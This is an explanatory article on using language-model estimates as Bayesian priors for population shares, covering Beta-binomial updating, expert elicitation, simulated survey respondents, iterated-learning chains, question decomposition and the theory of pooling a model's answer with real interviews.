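# Using language-model knowledge as a prior for Bayesian inference about human populations

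## Priors, samples and what a language model may know about a population

A regional health office wants to know what share of adults in its area think nurses should have to be vaccinated, but it can pay for only 50 interviews, which would give a rough estimate. Bayesian inference, a statistical method, lets the office combine those answers with what it knew before the interviews. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to get that earlier knowledge from language models, which learn from very large collections of text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The office needs to know how a model's answer compares with answers from a few dozen more people.

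The share in question is a population quantity, a number that describes a defined group of people and has one true but unknown value. Researchers usually estimate it from a random sample, in which every adult in the region has the same chance of an interview. The share in the sample will differ somewhat from the share in the population by chance. Statisticians call this difference sampling error, and its typical size is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of people in the sample. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error of 100 interviews at about 4.9 percentage points for a population split 60 to 40. Four times as many interviews would halve it. With 50 interviews and an even split, the typical error is about 7 points.

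### Updating a prior on 50 answers

Suppose the office suspects, before the first interview, that the share is around 30%. In a Bayesian analysis, it must express that suspicion as a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible values of the share, θ. The common choice for shares is the Beta distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, α and β. Its mean is α/(α+β), and its height at each value of θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). A Beta(6,14) prior has a mean of 6/20, or 30%, and gives a 95% probability to the range from 13% to 51%.

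Now 25 of the 50 people say yes. The likelihood is the probability of exactly that result, worked out for each possible value of θ. It is about 11% if the true share is 50%, 4% if it is 40%, and 0.14% if it is 30%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every value of θ and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. The outcome is the posterior, which describes what the office should believe after the interviews. Leaving out constants, the multiplication is

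θ⁵(1−θ)¹³ × θ²⁵(1−θ)²⁵ = θ³⁰(1−θ)³⁸,

and the right-hand side is the formula for a Beta(31,39) distribution. The general rule, which the textbook chapter *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, from Bayes Rules, derives, is that a Beta(α,β) prior and y yes answers from n people give a Beta(α+y, β+n−y) posterior. Yes answers add to the first number and no answers to the second.

This is why Beta(6,14) works like 20 imagined respondents, 6 of whom said yes. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, use α+β as a prior's effective sample size, a rule of thumb for how much data it would take to shift the prior if it were wrong. The posterior mean is 31/70, or 44%. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, another chapter of Bayes Rules, rewrites this fraction as a weighted average of the prior mean (30%, with weight 20/70) and the sample proportion (50%, with weight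 50/70).

The office could have given its 30% estimate ten times the weight by using Beta(60,140). This prior also has a mean of 30%, but it counts as 200 imagined respondents, so the same 25 yes answers move the estimate only to 85/250, or 34%. The table also includes a flat prior, Beta(1,1), under which every share from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The table's last column gives the 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true share with 95% probability according to the posterior.

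| Prior | Imagined respondents | 95% range before the interviews | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 2 | 3% to 97% | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| Beta(6,14) | 20 | 13% to 51% | 44% | 33% to 56% |
| Beta(60,140) | 200 | 24% to 37% | 34% | 28% to 40% |

The firmest prior produces the narrowest interval, and that interval excludes 50%, the share in the real interviews. The formula includes no check for this conflict. If the true share is 50%, the firm prior has made the office's estimate less accurate than it would have been with no prior, and has also made the office more confident. If the true share is 30%, the firm prior has reduced the error from an unusual sample, since 25 or more yes answers out of 50 would occur in only about 1 in 400 samples. More interviews reduce the influence of any prior, but the influence of a firm one falls more slowly. With 1,000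 interviews and half the people saying yes, the posterior means would be 49.6% under Beta(6,14) and 46.7% under Beta(60,140), and the second would still differ from the sample share by about twice the sampling error.

### Accuracy and calibration

Beta(6,14) and Beta(60,140) give the same best guess, 30%, so they are equally accurate. They differ in how large an error they allow for. Beta(6,14) has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is reasonable for a source whose guesses usually miss by about 10 points. Beta(60,140) has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. Judging it takes many questions, and one way is to measure coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. If a source that typically misses by 10 points gave every answer as a distribution as narrow as Beta(60,140),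 its 95% intervals would contain the truth a little less than half the time, assuming errors that follow a bell curve.

A prior with the wrong mean does limited damage if it is weak. Bayes Rules illustrates this with Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which participants were ordered to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. The textbook imagines a psychologist who expects very few people to obey and uses a Beta(1,10) prior, which has a mean of 9%. In the study, 26 of 40 participants (65%) went to the maximum shock, so the psychologist's posterior is Beta(27,24), with a mean of 53%. A Beta(10,100) prior, which has the same mean but ten times the weight, would have given a posterior mean of 24%. Even the weaker prior was overconfident in assigning a probability of only about one in a thousand to more than half of people obeying.

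An analyst who uses a language model's best guess also needs to know how far off it may be, and it is easy to ask for the spread among individuals instead. For example, individual weekly earnings in the region might have a standard deviation of $600, while a well-informed person might know the average to within about $50. The prior for the average should use the $50. In the standard model for averages, the weight of a prior, measured in respondents, is the square of the ratio between these two numbers, which is 144 here. Using $600 by mistake would give the prior the weight of a single respondent and discard nearly all of that person's knowledge.

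In three randomized experiments, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that even experts confuse uncertainty about an estimate with variation among individual outcomes (*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*). Prompts to language models often leave unclear which of the two the model should estimate. The prompt in *OpenEstimate* (2025), a set of tests of models' estimates from real-world data, has to specify that the standard deviation should describe uncertainty about the single true population value, not variation among individuals.

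A language model may give a stock answer even when clearly asked for its uncertainty. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict correlations between pairs of variables and to state its uncertainty as a standard deviation. It gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of 2,096 prompts, and in 46 of 50 cases when the researchers removed all context. When they asked what sample size the figure was based on, it gave 100 every time. Sampling error would produce a standard deviation of about 0.1 for a correlation near zero in a sample of 100, but no such sample existed, and the figure had no visible connection to how much the model knew about the variables.

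### Where informative priors came from before language models

Unlike the flat Beta(1,1), an informative prior such as Beta(6,14) carries specific knowledge. One obvious source is past data. In the main example of *Bayes Rules*, a campaign manager has 30 earlier polls in which a candidate averaged 45%, and turns them into a Beta(45,55) prior for the next poll. The political scientists Bruce Western and Simon Jackman used historical data this way in 1994, and Jeff Gill and Lee Walker built priors from interviews with experts in 2005, but few researchers followed them. *Improving studies of sensitive topics using prior evidence* (Lu and Traunmüller, 2026) reports that most social scientists who adopted Bayesian methods wanted the computational tools and kept their priors flat or nearly so.

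Elicitation means turning an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution. It relies on the idea that a probability can express a personal degree of belief, which Tony O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), traces at least to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts began to take such judgements seriously as an aid to decisions. Around the same time, psychologists, most famously Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, were documenting the errors people make in them. One is anchoring, in which a number people have just heard pulls their estimates towards it. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 participants in his courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and for the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for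 both than those who were asked about 2 million first. People are also overconfident. In some studies, as few as 65% of their 95% intervals contained the true value.

Elicitation protocols are designed to reduce these errors. One of the best known is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley for situations where hard data are sparse. O'Hagan describes a workshop from July 2014, part of a UK Department of Health project on the demand for care in 2035, in which five experts estimated how the rate of long-term physical conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, would change among people aged 85 and over. They spent the morning on training, a practice exercise and a dossier of the evidence, which keeps people from relying on whatever they happen to remember. Then each expert privately wrote down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median,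 and the quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. The extremes come first so that experts consider the full range before they settle on a best guess.

The five sets of answers differed widely. The experts discussed why, then agreed on what a "rational impartial observer" who had listened to them would believe. They decided that this observer would give a 20% chance to an increase of more than 4%. The final distribution was a curve fitted to several such judgements.

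This process took five specialists and a trained facilitator most of a day for three such distributions. Language models are appealing largely because they could save that time and effort. Their accuracy is also much easier to test than that of human experts. A rival protocol by Roger Cooke has experts answer some questions whose true values the facilitator already knows, and gives more weight to those who do well. O'Hagan notes that nobody has run a proper experiment on which protocol works best, since it would need many genuine experts and many quantities whose true values later become known. A language model, however, can answer thousands of questions with known answers.

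### Earlier evidence in list experiments

Surveys on sensitive topics show how an informative prior can help and how it can mislead. Many people who have sold their vote will not admit it to an interviewer. A list experiment lets them answer without admitting it. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates how common the sensitive behaviour is. Variation in the answers to the harmless statements adds noise, so the method needs far more respondents than a direct question would for the same precision.

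Lu and Traunmüller propose to make up for this with priors taken from direct questions, which are often already in the same survey. Their main case is a 2012 study of vote buying in Nicaragua. Asked directly, fewer than 3% of respondents said someone had offered them a gift for their vote, and 18% reported vote buying in their neighbourhood. The list experiment gave an estimate of 24%. Priors built from the direct question about individuals reduced the variance of the estimated share by 45%. Priors from the neighbourhood question reduced it by 75%, and using both reduced it by 82%.

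These gains in precision do not guarantee accuracy. The direct answers are too low because people hide what they did, so a prior built from them can pull the estimate strongly towards the wrong value. Lu and Traunmüller therefore compare the direct answers with the list experiment first, and widen the prior wherever the two differ by more than chance would explain. In their simulations, the resulting estimates were right on average regardless of how many people misreported. The choice of prior also changed the political conclusion. With the ordinary prior from the neighbourhood question, supporters of the centre-right PLC appeared more exposed to vote buying than independents. In a further model, which had widened priors and allowed for misreporting, that difference vanished and a difference between supporters of the left-wing FSLN and independents appeared. This gives some reason to distrust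 priors, although the list experiment alone was too noisy to detect a difference for either party.

### What text records about a population

Selby and colleagues ask whether a language model trained on much of the scientific literature could itself count as an expert. There are good reasons to expect a model to contain some information about a population. Statistical offices publish tables of incomes, illnesses and household sizes, and pollsters publish their results, so the training data may include the exact number an analyst wants, or last year's version of it. News reports repeat such figures and add the local circumstances behind them. Job advertisements, complaints about rent and forum conversations reveal a lot about how people live, even where no office has collected statistics.

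But text is an unrepresentative sample of events and people. O'Hagan points out that people underestimate the risk of driving because plane and train crashes make headlines and car crashes seldom do. A model trained on the same headlines could make the same error. People who write online differ from people who do not, and Bang and colleagues find that models' estimates are weaker for populations underrepresented online. Opinions also change after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. And for many questions about a particular region, no survey exists for a model to learn from.

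The health office can shrink its sampling error by interviewing more people. The model's error on a given question, as Bang and colleagues stress, is fixed, and asking the same model again does little to reduce it. A second model may not help much either, because it has probably learned from much the same public record. Even with only fifty interviews, the office can calculate how far off its estimate is likely to be, provided the sample is random and people answer truthfully. There is no such formula for the model's estimate of 30%, so the office can only look at how far off the model has been on similar questions.

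## Ways to get a prior out of a language model

The health office needs a distribution like Beta(6,14), with a centre and a width, but a language model produces text. The simplest method is to ask the model for the distribution. Researchers have also had models play experts or survey respondents, inferred a distribution from long series of guesses, and assembled one from the answers to easier questions. Several of these methods return only a best guess, or a description of how individuals differ, which an analyst can easily mistake for uncertainty about the population.

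### Asking for the distribution

*OpenEstimate* contains three versions of the direct request. In each, the model picks a family of distributions: normal for quantities whose estimates could be equally far off in either direction, lognormal for positive quantities with a long upper tail, such as house prices, or beta for shares. Depending on the version, the model then gives the parameters of that family, a mean and a standard deviation, or five quantiles, which are the values that the true figure has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

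A mean m and a standard deviation s are enough to determine a Beta distribution, because α+β = m(1−m)/s² − 1 and α is m times that sum. If a model answers 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, α+β is 0.3 × 0.7/0.01 − 1 = 20 and α is 30% of 20, or 6, so the prior is Beta(6,14). A Beta distribution has only two parameters and can't match five quantiles exactly, so the analyst looks for the closest fit. One worked example in the quantile prompt gives quantiles of 55%, 62%, 68%, 74% and 80% for the share of online shoppers who buy what they put in their cart. Beta(25,12) matches all five to within about a point.

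The same formula shows that a prior described as uncertain can still outweigh the data. Another example in the prompts, on the share of a city's people who prefer tea to coffee, has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, which the accompanying text calls "somewhat uncertain". The formula gives α+β = 95 for this example, almost twice the weight of the office's 50 interviews.

Asking for parameters can also lead to mistakes of scale. The lognormal parameter μ is the natural logarithm of the median, so for a median hourly wage of $30, μ should be ln 30, or about 3.4. A model that writes μ = 30 has put the median wage at e³⁰ dollars, which is more than $10 trillion. The *OpenEstimate* prompt includes a long warning about this and an instruction to check the answer by calculating e^μ. The prompt also warns that if a question uses millions of dollars, $3.5 million should be written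 as 3.5, not 3,500,000. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, still got units so wrong that its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models', and the researchers dropped it. Among models that could follow the instructions, the choice between the three prompts made little difference.

A model can also translate a person's own belief into a distribution, so the knowledge comes from the person. *LLM-Prior* (2025) reports that a description of a coin ending "I am quite confident in this belief" became Beta(5,5), whose 95% range of 21% to 79% is very wide for someone who is quite confident. In *LLM-BI*, Huang (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 the belief that a slope (how much one quantity rises with another) was surely positive, probably around 1.5 or 2, and very unlikely to exceed 10. One call returned a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another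 returned an exponential distribution with the same mean.

Huang considers both priors appropriate, but they differ a lot. The normal distribution gives a negative slope a 2% chance, while the exponential rules it out. The exponential makes values near zero the most likely and gives slopes above 5 an 8% chance, compared with about 0.1% under the normal. Huang had 100 data points, so the posterior was almost the same with either prior, but the choice could have mattered more with only ten.

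The wording of a prompt can also carry the researcher's beliefs into the prior. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that its prompts partly supplied the direction of each effect, while the sizes and uncertainties came from the models. Its records name only the model family, not the dated version, so nobody can reproduce those priors by rerunning the prompts.

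### Simulating a panel of experts

Selby and colleagues tried to imitate an expert panel like SHELF's with a single model. The model first wrote itself a role suited to the task, beginning "You are a...". Because models tend to give general advice or recommend a real expert, further instructions told it to follow a protocol and finish with a distribution that a program could read. The researchers asked for the views of an expert, a conference of experts and a non-expert, with and without mentioning SHELF.

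They compared the results with a published exercise in which six psychology researchers had built histograms of the effect sizes and correlations typical of their subfields. Most models centred their priors for effect sizes on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while OpenAI's GPT-4 centred its priors on about 0.5. The simulated expert's subfield made no noticeable difference. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the psychologists'. GPT-4 gave a symmetric hump, while the others gave U-shaped priors, with most of the probability near the two extremes.

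Nobody knows the true values in this exercise, so it measures how closely the models' answers resemble the psychologists', not how accurate they are, and the psychologists also disagreed with each other. It is more useful to know that answers differed more between models than between tasks. Selby and colleagues saw this again when they asked for priors on 25 proportions and probabilities from fields such as healthcare and marketing. Llama models gave weak priors and GPT models gave firmer ones. Mistral 7B, a small model, occasionally returned an α of 1,000 or more, which is equivalent to over a thousand imagined respondents. Switching models may therefore change the weight of the prior a great deal, even if the analyst has learned nothing new about the question.

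Selby and colleagues could check language models' answers about the weather against real data. They asked for distributions of daily temperature and rainfall in December in 25 cities, then counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to make better predictions than the language models. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum for calculating a standard deviation.

These models are now old, and better ones should contain more information about the weather. But the experts in a simulated conference would still lack the varied careers of real experts, because they all draw on the same training. Asking for a conference did make some models' answers more cautious, with more probability in the tails, but this was a change of style that added no information. AutoElicit, a method for regression models, instead rephrases the request many times and mixes the resulting distributions,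 which at least captures how much the answer depends on the wording.

### Simulating respondents

A language model can also simulate survey respondents. The analyst describes a person, asks the survey question, records the answer, and repeats this for hundreds of descriptions. Suppose 150 out of 500 simulated respondents say nurses should have to be vaccinated. These answers are not real interviews. If the analyst counted them as interviews, a flat prior would become Beta(151,351), with a 95% range from 26% to 34%.

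The simulation doesn't justify that width, because the interval reflects how precisely the calls have measured the model's own average answer, which may be far from the real share. With 5,000 simulated respondents and the same share of yes answers, the interval would shrink to between 29% and 31%, but the office would know no more about its region.

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found some very large gaps between simulated and real survey answers. In a US survey, 22.1% of real respondents reported a visit to an emergency room, but with two of five models, no simulated respondent did. Treating 500 such answers as interviews would produce a Beta(1,501) posterior and 95% confidence that the share is below 0.6%. The panels were also less varied than they looked, because each simulated person was described by four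 traits, such as gender, age band, region and education. A panel of 500 people therefore used between 57 and 120 distinct prompts, and a model answered repeats of the same prompt almost identically.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An analyst can therefore put the question once, as if to one respondent, and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of calling the model repeatedly. Bang and colleagues did this with three small open models that were bad at stating percentages, then rescaled the results with two constants fitted on other questions.

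The probability a model assigns to an answer can serve as an estimate of the share of people who would give that answer, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty about that share. For example, a probability of 50% for "yes" fits a Beta(500,500) distribution, under which the population almost certainly splits about evenly, and it fits the flat Beta(1,1) equally well. The chance that one randomly chosen person says yes equals the mean of the distribution, which is 50% in both cases.

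The two distributions give different probabilities for pairs of people. The chance that two random people both say yes is 25% under Beta(500,500) and 33% under Beta(1,1), because under the flat prior one yes is evidence that yes is common. Separate calls to the model cannot show this difference, because one simulated respondent's answer doesn't affect another's. The variation in their answers is a guess at how people differ from each other. To learn how strongly the model favors 50%, an analyst has to show it some data and see how far its estimate moves.

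### Chains of guesses

Psychologists use a method called iterated learning to elicit people's priors. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts it to GPT-4, which is now several generations old. For men's lifespans, a program gives GPT-4 the current age of a random man and prompts it to predict the age he will reach. If the answer is 80, the program draws a new current age at random between 1 and 80, say 34, and repeats the prompt with that age. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 such rounds and treated the final answers as a sample from GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans.

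A made-up example with only two possible lifespans shows why the starting age stops mattering. Suppose a guesser's prior is that a quarter of men die at 40 and the rest at 80, and that it answers by drawing at random from its posterior. If the man is over 40, the guesser answers 80. If he is 40 or younger, Bayes' rule gives a 40% chance that he will die at 40. After an answer of 40, the next age is always 40 or less, so the next answer has a 40% chance of being 40. After an answer of 80, the next age is 40 or less only half the time, so the chance that the next answer is 40 falls to 20%.

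If every chain starts from an answer of 40, the share of chains at 40 falls to 40% after one round, then to 28% and 25.6% after the next two, and settles at 25%, the prior probability of 40. The share also settles at 25% if every chain starts from 80. In general, if the current guesses follow the prior, and we draw data from each guess and then a new guess from the posterior given that data, the new guesses also follow the prior. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

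Zhu and Griffiths ran chains with GPT-4 on six everyday quantities for which psychologists had already run them with people: lifespans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems, cake baking times and the reigns of pharaohs. Judging by eye from published charts, they found that the most common values from GPT-4 and from people matched for all six. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

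The lifespan chain recovers a distribution over individual men. Its average could serve as an estimate of life expectancy, but its width is again variation among people. The health office would need a chain about a proportion, like the one Zhu and Griffiths ran with coins. They told GPT-4 how many of 10 flips had come up heads, and it predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The program then used the predicted share as the probability of heads to draw 10 new flips for the next round. The final answers piled up near 0% and 100%, as they do when people do the task. Taken literally, GPT-4's prior was that most coins are so biased that they nearly always land on one side.

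Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model only repeats the frequency it has seen, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next 10 flips, drawn at that rate, might contain 8 heads or 5, and the model then repeats the new frequency. The count wanders until it reaches 0 or 10 and stays there, because flips drawn at a rate of 0% or 100% all come out the same. The histogram ends up with the same two peaks, even though the model used no prior about coins.

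Varying the starting point can distinguish the two explanations. If the model has a real prior, the starting point should not affect where the chains end up. If the model copies, about 30% of the chains that start at 3 heads in 10 should end at all heads, as should about 70% of those that start at 7. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o mini closely followed the copying pattern. GPT-4o's chains nearly always ended at all heads, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at all heads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and the two Claude models' distributions centred on a fair coin. For life expectancy, the starting point did not matter for any of the models. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so either explanation could account for its coin result.

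A prior that a model really uses should also predict its other answers. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, and their results are at best weak evidence that GPT-4 uses the prior they recovered. For switching on, GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.86 with predictions from the recovered prior and 0.85 with predictions from a flat prior. For switching off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior's typical error was slightly smaller.

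### Breaking the question into parts

A language model may answer a question poorly but answer the smaller questions that make it up well. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses this to measure how identifiable someone is from an online post. Its method, BRANCH, estimates how many people match everything the post reveals. A language model orders the personal details and selects which earlier details each one depends on. It turns each step into a plain question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers, and answers each one separately. A program then combines the answers.

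An example with invented figures shows how to estimate the number of people who could have written a post by a pregnant nurse in a city of one million. If 1% of residents are nurses, there are 10,000 of them. If 88% of the nurses are women, that leaves 8,800, and if 3% of those women are pregnant, 264 people fit the description. If 1% of all residents are pregnant, multiplying the overall shares of nurses and pregnant people would give only 100, which is too low because nurses are mostly women of working age.

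Zheng and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of five of a reference figure. BRANCH with OpenAI's o3-mini was correct for 73% of texts, compared with 59% for the same model reasoning step by step without BRANCH. For texts with four or more personal details, the figures were 74% and 55%. About a quarter of the errors without BRANCH came from ignoring how details depend on each other. In one case, o3-mini used a general rate of 10% for social anxiety, although the writer was autistic and the rate among autistic people is about 50%.

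The comparison somewhat favours BRANCH, because the annotators built the reference figures in much the same way, by looking up shares and combining them. When Zheng and colleagues checked the annotators' procedure on 100 groups of known size, it was off by 22% on average, which is accurate enough for this purpose. The bigger problem for an analyst is that a factor of five is a lenient test except for rare groups. An estimate of 30% for the health office's question would count as correct if the truth were anywhere from 6% to 100%.

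Errors in the parts can also compound. On average, o3-mini was off by about 17% on single shares. If three shares were each 17% too high, their product would be 60% too high.

BRANCH returns one number. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) points out that this is convenient for software that uses the number as a target. A prior also needs a width, and rerunning BRANCH gives some indication of it. When Zheng and colleagues ran BRANCH five times with GPT-4o, it was correct for 86% of the posts on which the runs agreed fairly well and 49% of those on which they varied more. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, though it cannot reveal an error that every run repeats.

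Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024), in *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, combine the parts in a more elaborate way. Asked how many people in Nigeria own laptops, a model might bring in occupation and wealth. It names up to four relevant variables, picks pairs that influence each other, and states percentages for each variable and each pair. These percentages rarely fit together perfectly, so a program searches for the joint distribution p that makes

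−H(p) + Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − pᵢ)²

as small as possible. Here bᵢ is a percentage the model stated, pᵢ is the matching percentage under p, and wᵢ is the importance of getting it right. H(p) is the entropy, which is higher when p spreads its probability more evenly. The result stays close to the stated percentages and otherwise assumes as little as possible.

The method was no more accurate than asking the model directly. On questions from the World Values Survey, its distributions put an average of 16.3% of the probability on the wrong answers, compared with 16.6% for direct answers from the same model, GPT-4o mini. Results for time use and Airbnb listings were similarly close. Swapping some of the chosen variables for random ones made no significant difference either. Xia and colleagues suspect that their questions were too easy, since the model could already answer them directly. That would fit BRANCH's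 results, where the advantage was largest for texts with many details.

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) uses a language model to write entire statistical models. The user describes a problem in plain words, and Llama 3.3 70B writes about a thousand programs, each with its own assumptions and priors, in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models. Every program that runs produces a posterior from the user's data. The final answer is an average of these posteriors, weighted by each program's marginal likelihood, which is the probability it assigned to the data before being fitted to them.

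One test used 22 days of weather data, with rain on 8 days, including the last three. Many programs treated the days as independent and gave about a 36% chance of rain the next day. Others modelled each day as tending to resemble the one before, and gave about 67%. A plain average of all the programs gave 57%. The weighted average gave 79%, because a single program that modelled longer spells of weather had most of the weight. In a test on opinion polls, 568 of 1,024 programs ran and one received nearly all the weight, but the weighted average was not obviously better than a plain average.

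Before there are any data, all the programs have equal weight, so their average is a prior. The width of this prior reflects the programs' disagreement about how to model the problem, which a single stated distribution leaves out. But all the programs come from one language model, and averaging cannot correct an assumption they share.

### Whether the methods recover the same belief

If a model had one stable belief about a share, all these methods should recover it, and asking twice should give the same answer. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measured how much the probabilities that models state vary when the prompt stays the same. The standard deviation averaged about 10 percentage points, roughly the same as that of the Beta(6,14) prior. Averaging over repeated calls would remove most of that noise. Telling the models that they would be scored by squared error changed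 the answers of GPT and DeepSeek models by about as much as repeating the original prompt did, but it changed Llama's by 22 points.

Changing the form of the answer has larger effects. Doudkin asked the same simulated people to tick the options that applied to them and, separately, to give a probability for each option. In three surveys, 66 of 128 combinations of model and option received no ticks, but all 128 received some probability. However, the probabilities could be far too high. On a German question that allowed at most two choices, real people's answers added up to 192%, while two models' probabilities added up to 620% and 760%. Asking the same models directly for the population's percentages gave an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the simulated people who ticked options.

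Few studies check whether another method would have given the same result. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) relies on stated distributions because reading token probabilities and sampling repeatedly were both impractical at its scale. Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's chains with people's chains, but not with distributions GPT-4 stated when asked. Similar direct prompts often lead to similar best guesses, but there is little evidence that a model has one particular degree of uncertainty to measure. The health office should record the model version, prompt wording and method along with the 30%, because changing any of them could have produced a different prior.

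## The theory of when an imperfect prior improves an estimate

A language model has given the health office an estimate of 30%, with a stated uncertainty that depends partly on how the office asked. The office could adopt this distribution as its own prior and update it with the 50 interviews. Or it could treat the 30% as evidence about the true share, and use the model's record of past errors to work out what that answer implies.

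### Adopting an answer or updating on it

Statisticians studied this choice for human experts long before language models existed. Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) considers a decision-maker who knows little about a quantity, asks several experts for distributions, and combines them into a prior. Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) proposed the first fully Bayesian theory of consulting experts. According to the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008), Morris saw consulting an expert as like performing an experiment, so the expert's answer is data.

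The decision-maker then needs a likelihood for that answer, the probability that this expert would answer 30% if the true share were 30%, or 40%, or 50%. Statisticians call this approach supra-Bayesian. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (1995) contrasts it with the linear opinion pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies and criticizes the many rules statisticians had proposed by then.

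Suppose the office knows the true answers to 40 earlier questions about health workers and tests the model on them. The model's answers are 4 points too low on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 9 points. If the new question resembles the old ones and the office knows nothing else about it, an answer of 30% implies a true share of about 34%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. If the model gives a standard deviation of 3 points for its answer, the office should ignore that figure unless the standard deviations the model gave for the 40 questions accurately predicted the size of its errors.

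In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that a decision-maker should multiply a calibrated expert's distribution by their own prior. If that prior is flat, the product is the expert's distribution. An office that adopts a language model's distribution unchanged is applying this special case, so it assumes that the model is calibrated on the kind of question being asked. If the office has its own beliefs, multiplying can count the same evidence twice, since those beliefs may come from news reports that the model also learned from.

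The office can't tell from the 30% alone how far off it is likely to be, so it needs a track record to get the likelihood. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) gives a forensic example in which Alice hears from two experts. Without data on their past performance, she is less persuaded by their opinions than either expert was by the evidence.

Asking the same model many times does not create a track record. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) describes how analysts can apply the supra-Bayesian approach to a single expert, with a noise term in the likelihood that accounts for inconsistent answers. This helps analysts estimate what the expert believes, but the belief may still be far from the truth.

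### Worth in respondents

Bang and colleagues summarize a model's track record in one number. Let V be the variance of one random respondent's answer, which for a yes-or-no question is p(1−p), where p is the true share. Let G be the model's mean squared error. Both are averages over a set of questions. The model's worth in respondents is

r = V/G.

The share in a random sample of r people has a mean squared error of V/r, so a model with a worth of r is, on average, as accurate as a random sample of r people. Bang and colleagues measured a worth of 23 for the best model they tested on older surveys. On a question with a 60/40 split, V is 0.24, so a worth of 23 gives a G of 0.24/23, or 0.0104. The square root of this, 10.2 percentage points, is the model's typical error.

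Because G averages squared errors, a few large errors can determine it. Suppose a model is off by 3 points on nine questions and by 30 points on a tenth, and opinion is nearly evenly split on all of them. The model is worth about 25 respondents overall, although it is as accurate as a sample of nearly 280 on the first nine questions and less accurate than a sample of three on the tenth. An analyst with a new question can't tell in advance whether the model's error will be small or large.

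### Pooling a model with interviews

The simplest way to combine the two sources is to treat the model's share, c, as the answers of w extra people. With a share x̄ among n real respondents, the estimate is

(n·x̄ + w·c)/(n + w).

This is the posterior mean under a Beta prior with mean c and α+β = w, so w sets the strength of the prior.

The error of this estimate is a weighted average of the sampling error and the model's error. If the interviews are a random sample, chance picks the respondents regardless of what the model answered, so the two errors are unrelated and the product of the two averages out to zero. The squared sampling error averages V/n and the model's squared error averages V/r, which gives a mean squared error of

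(n²·V/n + w²·V/r)/(n + w)² = V·(n + w²/r)/(n + w)².

With w = r, this simplifies to V/(n+r), the mean squared error of n+r real respondents. So 50 interviews pooled with a model worth 23 are worth 73. No other weight does better, because the error at any weight w exceeds V/(n+r) by

V·n(r − w)²/[r(n + w)²(n + r)],

which is never negative.

The office may not know r exactly, so it also matters how wrong the weight can be. Pooling beats the interviews alone, whose mean squared error is V/n, whenever

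n(w/r − 2) < w.

If w is at most 2r, the left side is zero or negative, so pooling helps at every sample size. If w = 3r, pooling helps with fewer than 3r interviews and hurts with more. It hurts most at 9r interviews, where the mean squared error is 12.5% higher than without the model and the typical error is about 6% higher.

The table applies the formula to a 60/40 question and a model worth 23 respondents.

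| Weight on the model (w) | Typical error with 50 interviews, in points | Typical error with 1,000 interviews, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (interviews only) | 6.9 | 1.55 |
| 11.5 (half its worth) | 5.9 | 1.54 |
| 23 (its worth) | 5.7 | 1.53 |
| 46 (twice its worth) | 6.1 | 1.55 |
| 69 (three times its worth) | 6.6 | 1.59 |
| 500 | 9.3 | 3.56 |

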